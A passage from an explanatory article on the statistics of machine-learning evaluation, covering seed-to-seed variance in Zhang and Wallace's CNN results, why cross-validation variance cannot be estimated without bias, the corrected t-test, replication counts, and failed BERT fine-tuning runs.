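| 200 | 89.73 (89.62–89.85) | 89.50 (89.27–89.68) | 0.23 |
| 400 | 89.80 (89.65–89.96) | 89.57 (89.13–89.81) | 0.23 |
| 600 | 89.84 (89.74–90.02) | 89.66 (89.35–89.90) | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 89.72 (89.57–89.88) | 89.55 (89.22–89.73) | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 89.82 (89.52–89.97) | 89.66 (89.47–89.94) | 0.16 |

The static version is ahead in all eight rows, although the ranges always overlap and no lead is larger than the width of either range. If the two versions were equally good, this would happen by chance once in 256 tries, so treating each overlap as a tie would discard evidence. The size of the leads is even stronger evidence. The average widths of the ranges imply standard deviations of about 0.12 for static and 0.16 for non-static vectors. Each lead therefore has a standard error of about 0.06, and the average lead of 0.24 points has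 a standard error of about 0.02.

On the other six datasets in this experiment, the non-static version does better in all 48 comparisons, so MPQA is the only exception to Zhang and Wallace's claim that non-static vectors are uniformly better. But all eight MPQA comparisons come from one study with fixed folds, so they do not show that static vectors would also do better on other folds.

### What averaging over folds hides

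Each of the 100 MR scores is an average over ten trained networks. If random variation in training is independent across networks, averaging ten fold scores divides the standard deviation by √10. A standard deviation of 0.17 for the cross-validation mean therefore implies about 0.17 × √10 ≈ 0.55 for a single training run. One hundred retrainings on a single fixed split would then typically span about 2.7 points, compared with the 0.87 that Zhang and Wallace report for the averaged scores.

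It is reasonable to assume that the fold scores are independent if every network gets its own random numbers. The ten training sets share most of their sentences, but those sentences stay the same in every replication, so they cannot cause variation between replications. Resetting the seed before each fold could break the assumption, because the same lucky starting weights might then help all ten networks. If this gave the fold scores a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of a single run would be about 0.40.

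*PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026) compares the two kinds of score directly. Ștefan and Nisioi collected 3,574 questions to Romanian presidents, with their answers, and trained classifiers to detect evasion using either three "clarity" labels or nine finer "evasion" labels. They also used an English dataset of US presidential interviews. They trained their main model with three seeds per language and measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The table gives standard deviations over the three seeds, in points.

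| Task | Seven-fold cross-validation | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| English clarity | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| English evasion | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Romanian clarity | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Romanian evasion | 1.1 | 3.7 |

Ștefan and Nisioi explain the contrast by the averaging over seven folds. That alone would make the test scores about √7, or 2.6, times as variable, but the ratios in the table range from about 3 to 19. The two columns differ in several other ways:

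- The test score comes from an ensemble that averages the probabilities of all seven models. This should make it steadier than the score of a single model.
- The Romanian test set has only 296 answers, and about 21 of them belong to the rarest clarity label. One more correct answer among those 21 raises recall for that label by almost 5 points.
- On the test set, an evasion prediction counts as correct if it matches any of three annotators. The training answers, which supply the validation folds, have one annotator each.
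- Early stopping picks the version of each model that scores best on its validation fold, and the cross-validation score comes from that same fold.

The seed also determines the folds, so these figures mix run-to-run variance with split variance. A standard deviation from three runs is also uncertain by about half. In the seed study, the Romanian model scores 74.3 on clarity, with a standard deviation of 2.3. In another experiment in the paper, with the same three seeds and apparently the same model, the score is 72.1 and the standard deviation is 1.1.

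Ștefan and Nisioi conclude that seed choice cannot explain the differences between model families, because the variation between seeds is smaller. This is convincing for large gaps, such as the 28 points on clarity between their best Romanian classifier and a simple word-count baseline. The 3.5 points between that classifier and a multilingual one are less convincing, because if both have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.3.

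### Choosing what to report

The range is one of several ways to summarise replications, and each answers a different question. For the MR baseline, they look like this:

| Summary | MR baseline | Question it answers | Effect of more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 80.69 to 81.56 | How low and how high did the scores go? | Widens |
| Standard deviation | 0.17 | How far from the average is a typical score? | Settles down |
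| Standard error | 0.017 | How precisely do the runs determine the average? | Shrinks |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.21 to 81.27 | Which long-run averages are plausible? | Shrinks |
| Plotted distribution | Density curve | Are the scores lopsided, or in separate clusters? | Becomes clearer |

The confidence interval is the most useful of these for choosing between two procedures, especially an interval for the difference between them. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the usual formula for an average, x̄ ± t·s/√n, where t is about 2.26 for ten runs and approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. The interval for height 7 is roughly 81.56 to 81.74. The interval for its lead over the baseline is about 0.3 to 0.5 points, which excludes zero.

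The standard error is the easiest to misunderstand. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns that readers may mistake it for the spread of the data, although it becomes tiny with enough observations, however much they vary. "81.24 ± 0.02" could suggest that the network's score hardly changes, even though a single pass can differ from the mean by half a point. A paper should therefore state what the number after the ± sign is. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students’ conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, only a handful of students noticed that a graph's error bars were unlabeled.

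That study also states that ranges and standard deviations cannot show whether two treatments differ. This is true when they are reported alone, but a reader who knows the number of runs can convert either into a standard error, as above.

The range's one real advantage is that it shows failed runs. Suppose one of the 1,000 networks behind the MR baseline had collapsed and given every sentence the same label. Its accuracy would have been about 50%, lowering the mean of its cross-validation by about 3 points. The result reported with a standard error would have changed only from 81.24 ± 0.02 to 81.21 ± 0.04, and nobody would have noticed. But the minimum would have dropped to about 78. The actual minimum is 80.69, so no such collapse happened.

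Zhang and Wallace's TREC results may include a milder failure. Four sets of filters, all of height 3, averaged 91.32 over ten passes, with a maximum of 91.55 and a minimum of 90.53. The minimum is more than three times as far from the average as the maximum. Without the lowest pass, the average would be 91.41, almost the same as the 91.42 for three sets. The minimum could also be a misprint, since the paper contains others, and the ten individual scores would show which it is. Printing all ten takes little more space than a mean and a range, and would let readers calculate any summary they wanted.

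A range is useful only if it comes from replicated runs. One of Ștefan and Nisioi's models, ELECTRA-large, gave every Romanian answer the same evasion label. They suggest that its pretraining method makes it prone to this on small, imbalanced datasets. Since they report only one result for that model, it is hard to tell whether the procedure always fails or this run was unlucky.

### How many replications

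The number of replications a comparison needs depends on the standard deviation s and the smallest difference Δ worth detecting. If both procedures have the same standard deviation and use separate random draws, each needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/Δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size Δ. The factor of 2 is there because the variances of the two procedures add up, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) explains for reinforcement learning. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) applies a similar calculation to AI agents. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine runs per agent give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 15 runs give a 95% chance.

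Using the standard deviations from Zhang and Wallace's 100 replications, the formula gives these numbers per setting:

| Dataset | Standard deviation | To detect 0.5 points | To detect 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subj | 0.10 | 1 | 4 |
| MR | 0.17 | 2 | 12 |
| Opi | 0.27 | 5 | 29 |
| CR | 0.32 | 7 | 41 |
| Irony (AUC) | 0.68 | 29 | 181 |

The smallest replication counts are too low because the formula assumes that the standard deviation is known. If a researcher has to estimate it from the same runs, detecting a half-point difference on MR takes about four replications per setting. Krishnamachari suggests at least ten seeds as a general rule and calls 30 comfortable. Zhang and Wallace's ten replications are enough to detect half-point differences on every dataset except Irony, but far too few to detect the 0.08-point difference on MR between 100 and 400 filters of height 7, which would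 take about 74 replications per setting.

Cross-validation does not reduce the training needed to overcome run-to-run variance. If a single run on MR has a standard deviation of 0.55 points, detecting a half-point difference in accuracy between two settings on one fixed split takes about 19 trained networks per setting, while two cross-validations take 20.

More replications also cannot show how the result would change with different folds. Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in a single run and wrongly treats them as a million independent observations. Similarly, Zhang and Wallace's 100 replications sample the randomness in training 100 times but use only one way of splitting the data. Height 7's lead of 0.41 points, about nine standard errors, is strong evidence that it beats the baseline on these ten folds of MR. The lead could be larger or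 smaller on another set of folds, and the standard error of 0.045 does not include that uncertainty.

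## What statistical theory says about repeating cross-validation

An error bar that also covered new folds and new sentences would have to measure how much the cross-validation mean would typically change if someone drew a new dataset from the same source and repeated the whole experiment. The usual standard error, s/√n, does not measure this, because cross-validation errors are not independent. The training sets overlap, and every sentence in one network's test fold is used to train the other nine networks.

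### Three parts of the variance

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this dependence does to the variance. Let eᵢ again be the error on sentence i, n the number of sentences and m the number in each fold. Cross-validation treats all sentences alike, so the covariance between two errors (how strongly they vary together) can have only two values: ω if the sentences are in the same fold and γ if they are in different folds. If σ² is the variance of a single error, the variance of the cross-validation mean is

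σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n) ω + ((n − m)/n) γ

The first term comes from which sentences happen to be in the dataset. The second arises because one trained network classifies the whole fold, so a poor network raises the error on every sentence in that fold. The third comes from the overlap between training sets, and from the fact that each test fold is used to train all the other networks.

On MR, the weights of the three terms are 1/10,662, about 0.1 and about 0.9, so the weight on γ is roughly 9,600 times the weight on σ². At 81% accuracy, σ² is 0.154, and the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.38 points. If ω is zero and errors in different folds have a correlation of 0.0001, the third term nearly doubles the variance and raises the standard error to 0.53 points.

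### Why no formula recovers the variance

Bengio and Grandvalet's main theorem concerns unbiased estimators, formulas whose average over many datasets equals the true value. They proved that no formula applied to the errors from one cross-validation is an unbiased estimator of its variance for every possible distribution of the data. The argument is short:

1. The target is a weighted sum of σ², ω and γ, which all involve errors multiplied in pairs. A formula that is right for every distribution can therefore use only such products.
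2. By symmetry, only three averages matter: the average of eᵢ², the average product of two errors in the same fold, and the average product of two errors in different folds. If μ is the expected error, their expected values are σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ².
3. To match the variance, the weights on these averages must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These add up to 1.
4. To cancel the unwanted μ², the weights must add up to 0, which is impossible.

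With the weights from step 3, the formula is the square of the cross-validation mean, which on average exceeds the variance by μ². Subtracting μ² would remove the bias, but the researcher doesn't know μ and ran the cross-validation to estimate it.

Bengio and Grandvalet also explain the result by splitting the errors into uncorrelated components. The cross-validation mean is one of these components, and a single dataset gives only one observation of it, which is not enough to estimate its spread. They add that splitting the dataset into folds again does not help, because further splits "would not provide independent realizations" of the errors. If the 10,662 sentences happen to be unusually easy to classify, every new split will contain the same easy sentences.

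Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, describe the same obstacle in terms of fold scores. The mean, variance and correlation of the scores are all unknown, but the scores provide only two statistics for estimating these three quantities, their average and their sample variance. The sample variance is on average the true variance times (1 − correlation). A sample variance of 1 therefore fits a true variance of 1 with no correlation as well as it fits a true variance of 2 with a correlation of 0.5. For ten folds, the standard error of the mean is 0.32 in the first case and 1.05 in the second.

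The theorem does not rule out unbiased estimators that rely on an assumption. One would exist if γ were known to be zero, as it is when every training set and test set is drawn separately. The theorem also does not give the size of the bias in ordinary formulas, so Bengio and Grandvalet measured it by simulation, using linear regression with 30 input variables.

In their first experiment, they drew ten independent training sets and ten independent test sets, and repeated this 100,000 times. Even in this ideal setting, the formula that treats all test errors as independent greatly underestimated the variance, because errors made by the same fitted line are correlated. In the second experiment, they ran ten-fold cross-validation with training sets of 60 to 600 examples. The γ term was a large part of the variance for small samples, but the σ² term dominated for large ones because every training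 set produced nearly the same line. When they made 5% of the examples outliers, with values about ten times as large, the γ term was of the same order as the σ² term, even with 20 examples per fitted parameter. They expect the same wherever the fitted model changes a lot with its training data, as neural networks often do.

### The corrected t-test

A few years earlier, Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, had taken the other route and made an assumption about the correlation. They studied a slightly different scheme, in which a researcher draws J random divisions of the data, each with n₁ training and n₂ test examples, and averages the J scores. If a single score has variance σₛ² and any two scores have correlation ρ, then

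Var(average) = σₛ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

As J grows, the second part approaches zero and the variance approaches ρσₛ². More splits of the same dataset cannot reduce the variance below that value.

To estimate ρ, Nadeau and Bengio assumed that the error on an example depends only on that example and the size of the training set. Two scores are then correlated only because their test sets share examples, and ρ equals the fraction of the data used for testing. For MR, each test set holds a tenth of the sentences, so ρ = 0.1. A single test set of 1,066 sentences has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the floor is 1.2 × √0.1, or 0.38 points. This equals the binomial standard error of one test on all 10,662 sentences. Under this assumption, endless splitting of MR is therefore only as precise as testing once on the whole dataset.

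The same assumption repairs the t-test, which divides the average difference between two procedures by its standard error. Let s² be the sample variance of the J differences. The ordinary test uses s²/J as the variance of the average. But s² is on average only (1 − ρ) times the true variance, so the correct multiplier is 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ). With ρ equal to the test share, this becomes

(1/J + n₂/n₁) s²

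Ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation give 100 differences, with nine training sentences for every test sentence. The ordinary variance multiplier is 1/100, and the corrected one is 1/100 + 1/9, or about 0.121. Their square roots give standard errors of 0.10 and 0.35 standard deviations. The next table shows the standard errors for fewer and more repetitions.

| Repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation | Ordinary standard error | Corrected standard error | Ratio |
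|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 s | 0.459 s | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.183 s | 0.380 s | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.100 s | 0.348 s | 3.5 |
| 30 | 0.058 s | 0.338 s | 5.9 |
| 100 | 0.032 s | 0.335 s | 10.6 |

The ordinary standard error keeps falling towards zero as repetitions are added, while the corrected one barely changes after ten. Suppose procedure A leads B by 0.4 points on average and the 100 differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The ordinary test gives t = 2.7, which most researchers would call significant, but the corrected test gives t = 0.8, which is no evidence of a difference.

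Nadeau and Bengio tried the tests on a letter-recognition dataset with 20,000 examples. They drew 500 samples of 300 examples and compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which they had deliberately handicapped so that the two were about equally accurate. When there was no real difference, each test should have reported one in about 10% of samples. The ordinary test on resampled scores had a much higher false-positive rate, which they call "ridiculously high". The corrected test's rate was close to 10% or slightly below. Using more than 15 splits barely improved its ability to detect real differences.

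Zeng and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. In 420 simulated scenarios, tests that ignore the dependence between folds had an average false positive rate of 19% after one round of ten-fold cross-validation, instead of the intended 5%. The rate rose towards 100% with more repetitions. This follows from the formulas, because one procedure will be slightly ahead by luck on any particular dataset, and repeating cross-validation estimates that lead more precisely while the ordinary standard error shrinks towards zero.

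The correction is still an approximation. Nadeau and Bengio derived it for independently drawn splits, whereas the folds of a single pass never overlap, and they note that it can overstate or understate the variance depending on the true ρ. For neural networks there is a reason to expect overstatement, which Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, set out. Two networks trained on different splits may get different sentences wrong, so their scores are less alike than shared test sentences alone would suggest. Let r be the test share multiplied by the correlation between two networks' errors on the same sentences. K splits are then worth roughly as much as one test set that is

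K / (1 + (K − 1) r)

times as large. If a fifth of the data is used for testing and all models make the same errors, r is 0.2 and the gain can never exceed 5. If the correlation is only 0.5, the limit is 10. In simulations by Eve and colleagues with this test share, ridge regression reached 4.8 after 200 splits and a small neural network reached 10.

### Whether a test gives the same answer twice

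A significance test comparing learning algorithms might give a different result when the comparison is repeated with new folds. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, argue that researchers should judge a test by this sensitivity as well as by its rates of false positives and missed differences. They say a test has low replicability if its outcome depends strongly on how the data were partitioned.

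Suppose that, on one dataset, a fraction q of all possible partitions leads to a significant result. Two researchers who each draw a partition at random will agree on significance with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 82% at q = 0.9 and 50% at q = 0.5. In related work from the same year, Bouckaert developed an efficient estimator of this kind of agreement. Agreement depended on both how the data were sampled and which test was used. Sign tests, which count only how often each procedure wins, did so badly that Bouckaert advised against them.

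Dietterich's 5×2 test compares two classifiers by running two-fold cross-validation five times. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) reports that Bouckaert and Frank found this test unsatisfactory and opted for Nadeau and Bengio's corrected test. The 5×2 test estimates the variance from all ten differences in accuracy but takes only the first as the measured difference between the classifiers, so a different first split can easily change the result. The corrected test averages the differences over every split, so after ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, the result depends little on how the data happened to be partitioned.

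A test can be highly replicable without being valid. The ordinary t-test with a thousand repetitions would give the same result almost every time, but in Zeng and colleagues' simulations that result would nearly always be a false positive. A significant result may also fail to replicate. *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments* (2024) used simulations that included comparisons of two classifiers by k-fold cross-validation. A p-value just under 0.05 was little better than a coin flip at predicting whether the result would replicate. For a replication probability of around 0.95, the paper recommends lowering the threshold to 0.003 or below.

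### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

Vanwinckelen and Blockeel (2012), in *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation*, object to repeating cross-validation at all. The average over repetitions converges on the mean of all possible ten-fold cross-validations of the one dataset used. That mean is of no interest in itself, and it may differ both from the accuracy of one trained model on new cases and from the average accuracy of the learning procedure.

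They tested this on nine public datasets, treating each as a complete population. From each they drew a sample of 200 or 1,000 examples, as if that were all the data a researcher had. They trained two classifiers on it, the decision-tree learner C4.5 and naive Bayes, and used one, ten or thirty rounds of ten-fold cross-validation to build a 95% confidence interval. Since they had the rest of the population, they could check whether the interval contained the true accuracy of the model trained on the full sample. Counting up the 18 intervals in each of their settings gives these results:

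| Rounds of cross-validation | Intervals containing the true accuracy, 200 examples | Intervals containing the true accuracy, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| 10 | 5 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| 30 | 2 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

Repeating cross-validation narrows the confidence interval because the formula counts each repetition as a new set of test examples. With C4.5 and 200 examples from the census dataset adult, one round gave an interval of 65.8% to 78.2%, which contains the true accuracy of 76.1%. After thirty rounds the interval was 71.0% to 73.3%, which lies entirely below the true accuracy.

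Part of the problem is that training on only 90% of the sample biases the estimates downward. Of the 29 intervals that missed the true accuracy after thirty rounds, 21 were too low. The other eight were too high, which a smaller training set does not explain. The largest of these errors was on a chess dataset, where naive Bayes averaged 90.5% over thirty rounds but had a true accuracy of 85.6%. The 200 sampled positions were probably easier to classify than the population, and every repetition reused them.

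Vanwinckelen and Blockeel conclude that repeated cross-validation is not useful for judging a model that someone intends to use. Their evidence is much stronger against the intervals than against the averages. In their tables, increasing the number of rounds from one to thirty reduces the average distance between estimated and true accuracy from 3.6 to 2.9 points with 200 examples, and from 1.3 to 1.2 points with 1,000. The intervals become 5.5 times narrower, far more than these small improvements justify.

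*Look before you leap* (2015), a later paper on learner evaluation, stresses that judging one trained model and judging a learning procedure need separate methods. A theorem by Bates and colleagues on linear regression supports using cross-validation to judge procedures. But the usual confidence interval is too narrow for that purpose as well, and they found that it can contain the true error far less often than its stated confidence level implies.

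Their remedy is nested cross-validation. It holds out one fold, runs a complete cross-validation on the remaining folds, and compares the resulting estimate with the error on the held-out fold. Part of the gap comes from that fold's small size, and the procedure subtracts an estimate of this part. The remainder, averaged over many such comparisons, indicates how far off a cross-validation estimate typically is. Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem does not rule this out, because the inner cross-validations train many additional models, which gives more than one set of errors.

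Another way to work around the theorem is to obtain two independent results. Nadeau and Bengio's second proposal splits the dataset into two disjoint halves, runs the evaluation on each, and uses the squared difference to estimate the variance. They suggest repeating this with five to ten different splits. The estimate should be conservative because it describes training on smaller samples, where they expect results to vary more. Zeng and colleagues' SHARP test also repeatedly splits the data in half. This produces pairs of independent statistics, which make it possible to estimate the variance and the correlation separately, as ordinary fold scores do not.

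### What retraining on the same folds can reduce

All of this theory concerns new divisions of the data or new data. Zhang and Wallace changed neither in their 100 replications, and a decomposition by Eve and colleagues shows what such retraining can achieve. Take one trained model and one test set, and let δ be the measured error minus the model's true error on the whole population. The variance of δ, which Eve and colleagues call evaluation noise, has two parts:

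Var(δ) = Var(E[δ | split]) + E(Var[δ | split])

The shared part of the error is common to every model trained on this split and comes from which examples happen to be in the test set. The fit-specific part depends on which of those examples a particular network gets wrong.

Retraining R times on the same split and averaging the scores divides the fit-specific part of the variance by R. It also averages out real differences in quality between networks trained with different seeds, which are not evaluation noise. Retraining does not change the part of the variance that all runs on the split share, and only a new split can. The fit-specific part is zero for a support vector machine.

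In fixed-fold replication, this has to be applied to a whole pass, in which the ten folds together already test every sentence. New folds change which other sentences the network has learned from when it classifies each one, which reduces split variance. Sampling variance remains because new folds add no new sentences.

For MR, the binomial formula gives an error of about 0.38 points for a single pass, and the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.17 points. If all the run-to-run variance comes from networks getting different sentences wrong, the part of the error common to all passes is √(0.38² − 0.17²), or about 0.34 points. If some of that variance comes from networks that are better or worse overall, the common part is closer to 0.38. Averaging 100 passes reduces the contribution of training to 0.017 points, but reduces the total error only from about 0.38 to 0.34. The 0.38 and 0.34 estimates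 ignore the covariance between folds, so they are probably too low.

Sampling of sentences adds less uncertainty to a comparison of two procedures than to either accuracy alone, because sentences that are hard for both cancel out. The remaining uncertainty depends on how much the difference between the procedures varies from sentence to sentence. Filters of height 7 beat the baseline on MR by 0.41 points, about nine standard errors when only training varies. Suppose the difference in the two procedures' chances of classifying a sentence correctly has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across sentences. Sampling then adds a standard error of 20/√10,662, or 0.19 points, and the lead is only about two standard errors. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it would be nearly four. Zhang and Wallace could have calculated the real standard deviation by counting how often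 each procedure classified each sentence correctly across their 100 replications. Readers cannot calculate it from the published means and ranges.

The corrected t-test also requires care with replicated runs, because one hundred passes on fixed folds produce 1,000 fold scores per procedure but only ten splits. A researcher should average each fold's difference over the replications, then apply the test to the ten averages with the multiplier 1/10 + 1/9. Counting the scores as 1,000 splits would reduce the multiplier to 1/1,000 + 1/9, as if the experiment had sampled more variation in the data than it did.

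Zhang and Wallace could have drawn new folds for each pass without any extra training, and the average would then have smoothed out random variation from the folds as well as from the seeds. The range would have combined both sources of variation without showing how much came from each.

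## Experiments that separate the sources of variation

To measure how much each source of variation contributes, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the others fixed. Bouthillier and colleagues did this on five tasks. Two used BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify text. One of these used SST-2, the film-review dataset that Zhang and Wallace also used, and the other used RTE, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The other three tasks were classifying small images, outlining objects in photographs, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule.

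They fixed the settings for each task and then varied one source at a time: the data, the initial weights, the order of the training examples, dropout, and random alterations to training images. They used 200 different seeds for each source and kept the other sources at their starting values. To vary the data, they drew training examples at random with replacement and tested on examples they had not drawn.

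Resampling the data produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of examples. Since the binomial formula matched the variance from resampling, most of that variance seems to come from which examples end up in the test set. Zhang and Wallace's fixed folds held this largest source of variance constant.

Bouthillier and colleagues also studied the search for good settings, such as the learning rate. They ran each of three common search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search and every other random choice fixed. On average, repeating the search changed the score about as much as new initial weights did. The total variance on a task was about as large as the typical improvement from one published method to the next.

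### Why the contributions do not add up

It is tempting to add these variances to get a total, but Bouthillier and colleagues warn that the sources are not independent. Suppose a score depends on the initial weights and on the order of the examples. It has an average μ, a part a that depends only on the weights, a part b that depends only on the order, and a part c that depends on the combination:

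score = μ + a + b + c

Varying both the weights and the order gives a variance of Var(a) + Var(b) + Var(c), where a is the effect of the weights, b is the effect of the order, and c is the effect of their particular combination. Varying only the weights gives Var(a) + Var(c) on average, because new weights also make a new combination. Varying only the order likewise gives Var(b) + Var(c). Adding the two single-source results therefore counts Var(c) twice.

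*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the final loss, the quantity that training reduces, varied between runs of a language model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. The two single-source variances add up to 1.63 times the full variance. By the equations above, the combination of initial weights and order accounts for about 63% of the full variance, although this is a rough figure because each condition had only five runs. In *The FID Lottery*, which varied three sources in an image generator, the single-source variances add up to 1.29 times the total.

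Seeds that leave one source of randomness fixed are therefore less damaging than they might seem. The seeds in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* did not change the order of the data, but in the language model above, changing only the initial weights produced 93% of the full standard deviation.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* describes an experiment that paired the initial weights from each of ten pretraining seeds with the data orders from the others. A seed's original score did not predict how its weights performed with other orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how its order performed with other weights (0.02). A good seed may therefore mean little outside its own combination of weights and data order, though each pairing had only one run, so some of the variation could be residual noise.

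Holding a source of variation fixed also makes an average less precise, even though the scores vary less between runs. Runs that share a fixed source have correlated scores, so Nadeau and Bengio's formula for repeated splits applies, and averaging more runs cannot reduce the variance below a certain value.

Bouthillier and colleagues compared the precision of various averages with that of an ideal one, in which every run has new data, new seeds and its own search for settings. Averaging 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights was at best as precise as averaging two ideal runs. When only the data varied, averaging 100 runs was as precise as averaging between 2 and 10 ideal runs, depending on the task. When everything except the search varied, the equivalent was between 2 and 100 ideal runs. Each set of 100 runs took about 21 hours of computing, while 100 ideal runs took 1,070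 hours.

### Fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, pairing every set of initial weights with every data order. Of the model's 340 million weights, only the 2,048 in the final layer start from random values, since the rest come from pretraining. Besides RTE and SST-2, they used MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. They used 25 sets of weights and 25 orders on each dataset (625 runs), except on the larger SST-2, where they used 15 of each. The table gives standard deviations in points.

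| What varied | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and order | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
| Order only | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 0.28 |
| Weights only | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that the initial weights and the data order contribute about equally to the variance. The table also shows that fixing either one reduces the variance only slightly. On RTE, fixing the initial weights removes about 8% of it and fixing the order about 6%, so roughly 85% depends on the combination of the two.

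They also argue that some seeds are better than others, because the best and worst seeds on each dataset differed significantly. This test is too lenient, because the best and worst of 25 seeds will show a gap even if all the seeds are equally good. With 25 seeds there are 300 possible pairs, and after a standard correction for that, only two of their eight comparisons remain significant, namely initial weights on MRPC and data order on SST-2. Better evidence comes from one set of initial weights that ranked first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST-2. Such consistently high rankings would be very unlikely if initial weights made no difference.

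The best of the 625 runs on RTE reached 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. A researcher could have presented those 7 points as the benefit of a new method when only the seed had changed.

### Failed runs and their causes

On the three smaller datasets, some of Dodge and colleagues' runs did no better than always guessing the most common label. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) call these "failed runs" and try to explain them in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*.

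Many researchers had blamed failed fine-tuning runs on small training sets. To test this, Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and fine-tuned BERT-large on each with 25 seeds. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. But when they trained for as many steps as on the full datasets, only one run failed across all three. The number of training steps therefore mattered more than the number of examples.

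The other popular explanation was that fine-tuning makes the model forget what it learned in pretraining. Failed models had forgotten some of it, but they had not learned the new task either. Their training loss stayed near ln 2, the value for guessing between two labels. In the failed run the researchers examined in detail, the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, had almost vanished in the lower layers, so most of the network had stopped learning.

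Part of the cause was a missing correction in the standard recipe. The recipe used Adam, an optimiser that scales its steps by running averages of past gradients. These averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam's designers included a correction, which amounts to replacing the step size α at step t with

αₜ = α √(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

Adam's bias correction multiplies the step size by about 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. BERT's original fine-tuning recipe left the correction out, so many of its early steps were three to six times too large. Fine-tuning on RTE takes only about 470 steps, so the omission affected much of the training.

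Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes instead of three. The table compares the two recipes over 25 seeds. The scores are accuracy for RTE, F1 for MRPC and, for CoLA, a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect predictions.

| | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, average | 50.9 | 84.0 | 45.6 |
| Standard recipe, standard deviation | 4.5 | 3.9 | 25.6 |
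| New recipe, average | 67.3 | 90.3 | 62.1 |
| New recipe, standard deviation | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Always guessing the more common label scores 53% on RTE, so the standard recipe usually failed there. The recipe's standard deviation was only 4.5 because most runs were equally bad. An earlier remedy, Mixout, raised the average on RTE to 65.3 but also raised the standard deviation to 7.9, probably because it turned some failures into successes. A standard deviation is hard to interpret without the number of failed runs.

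Some training runs still fail. Bui and Wang's RoBERTa-large model (2026) collapsed with one seed and trained well with another. *Persuasion Index* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa with ten seeds on fixed splits of several datasets of persuasive text. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On another, accuracy varied by only 2.2 points, but one run never correctly identified a positive example.

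Wrong labels can also make failure depend on the random seed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped 40% of the training labels and fine-tuned Llama-2 with three extra seeds. One run was unharmed, one lost 11% and one collapsed. The paper suggests that this level of noise is close to a threshold, where the seed determines whether training collapses.

### Different results from the same seed

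Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, compared the effect of rounding differences in graphics processors with the effects of other sources of randomness. These rounding differences remain even when every seed is fixed. For each source, Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times and recorded the standard deviation of its accuracy.

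| What varied | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 |
| Order of examples | 0.25 |
| Random alterations to training images | 0.23 |
| Rounding in the graphics library | 0.22 |
| All four | 0.26 |
| One initial weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 |

Rounding alone caused almost as much variation as completely new initial weights. The first four variances add up to 3.2 times the variance with all four sources active, because adding them counts much of the same variation more than once.

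In the experiment in the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number can represent, about 0.0000000005. The altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.3 points after two and 10.4 points after three. The gap later shrank as both networks improved, but they ended up as different classifiers. Training amplifies any small difference, so its source matters little. Its timing also matters little. When the researchers kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then let it vary, the final scores varied almost as much.

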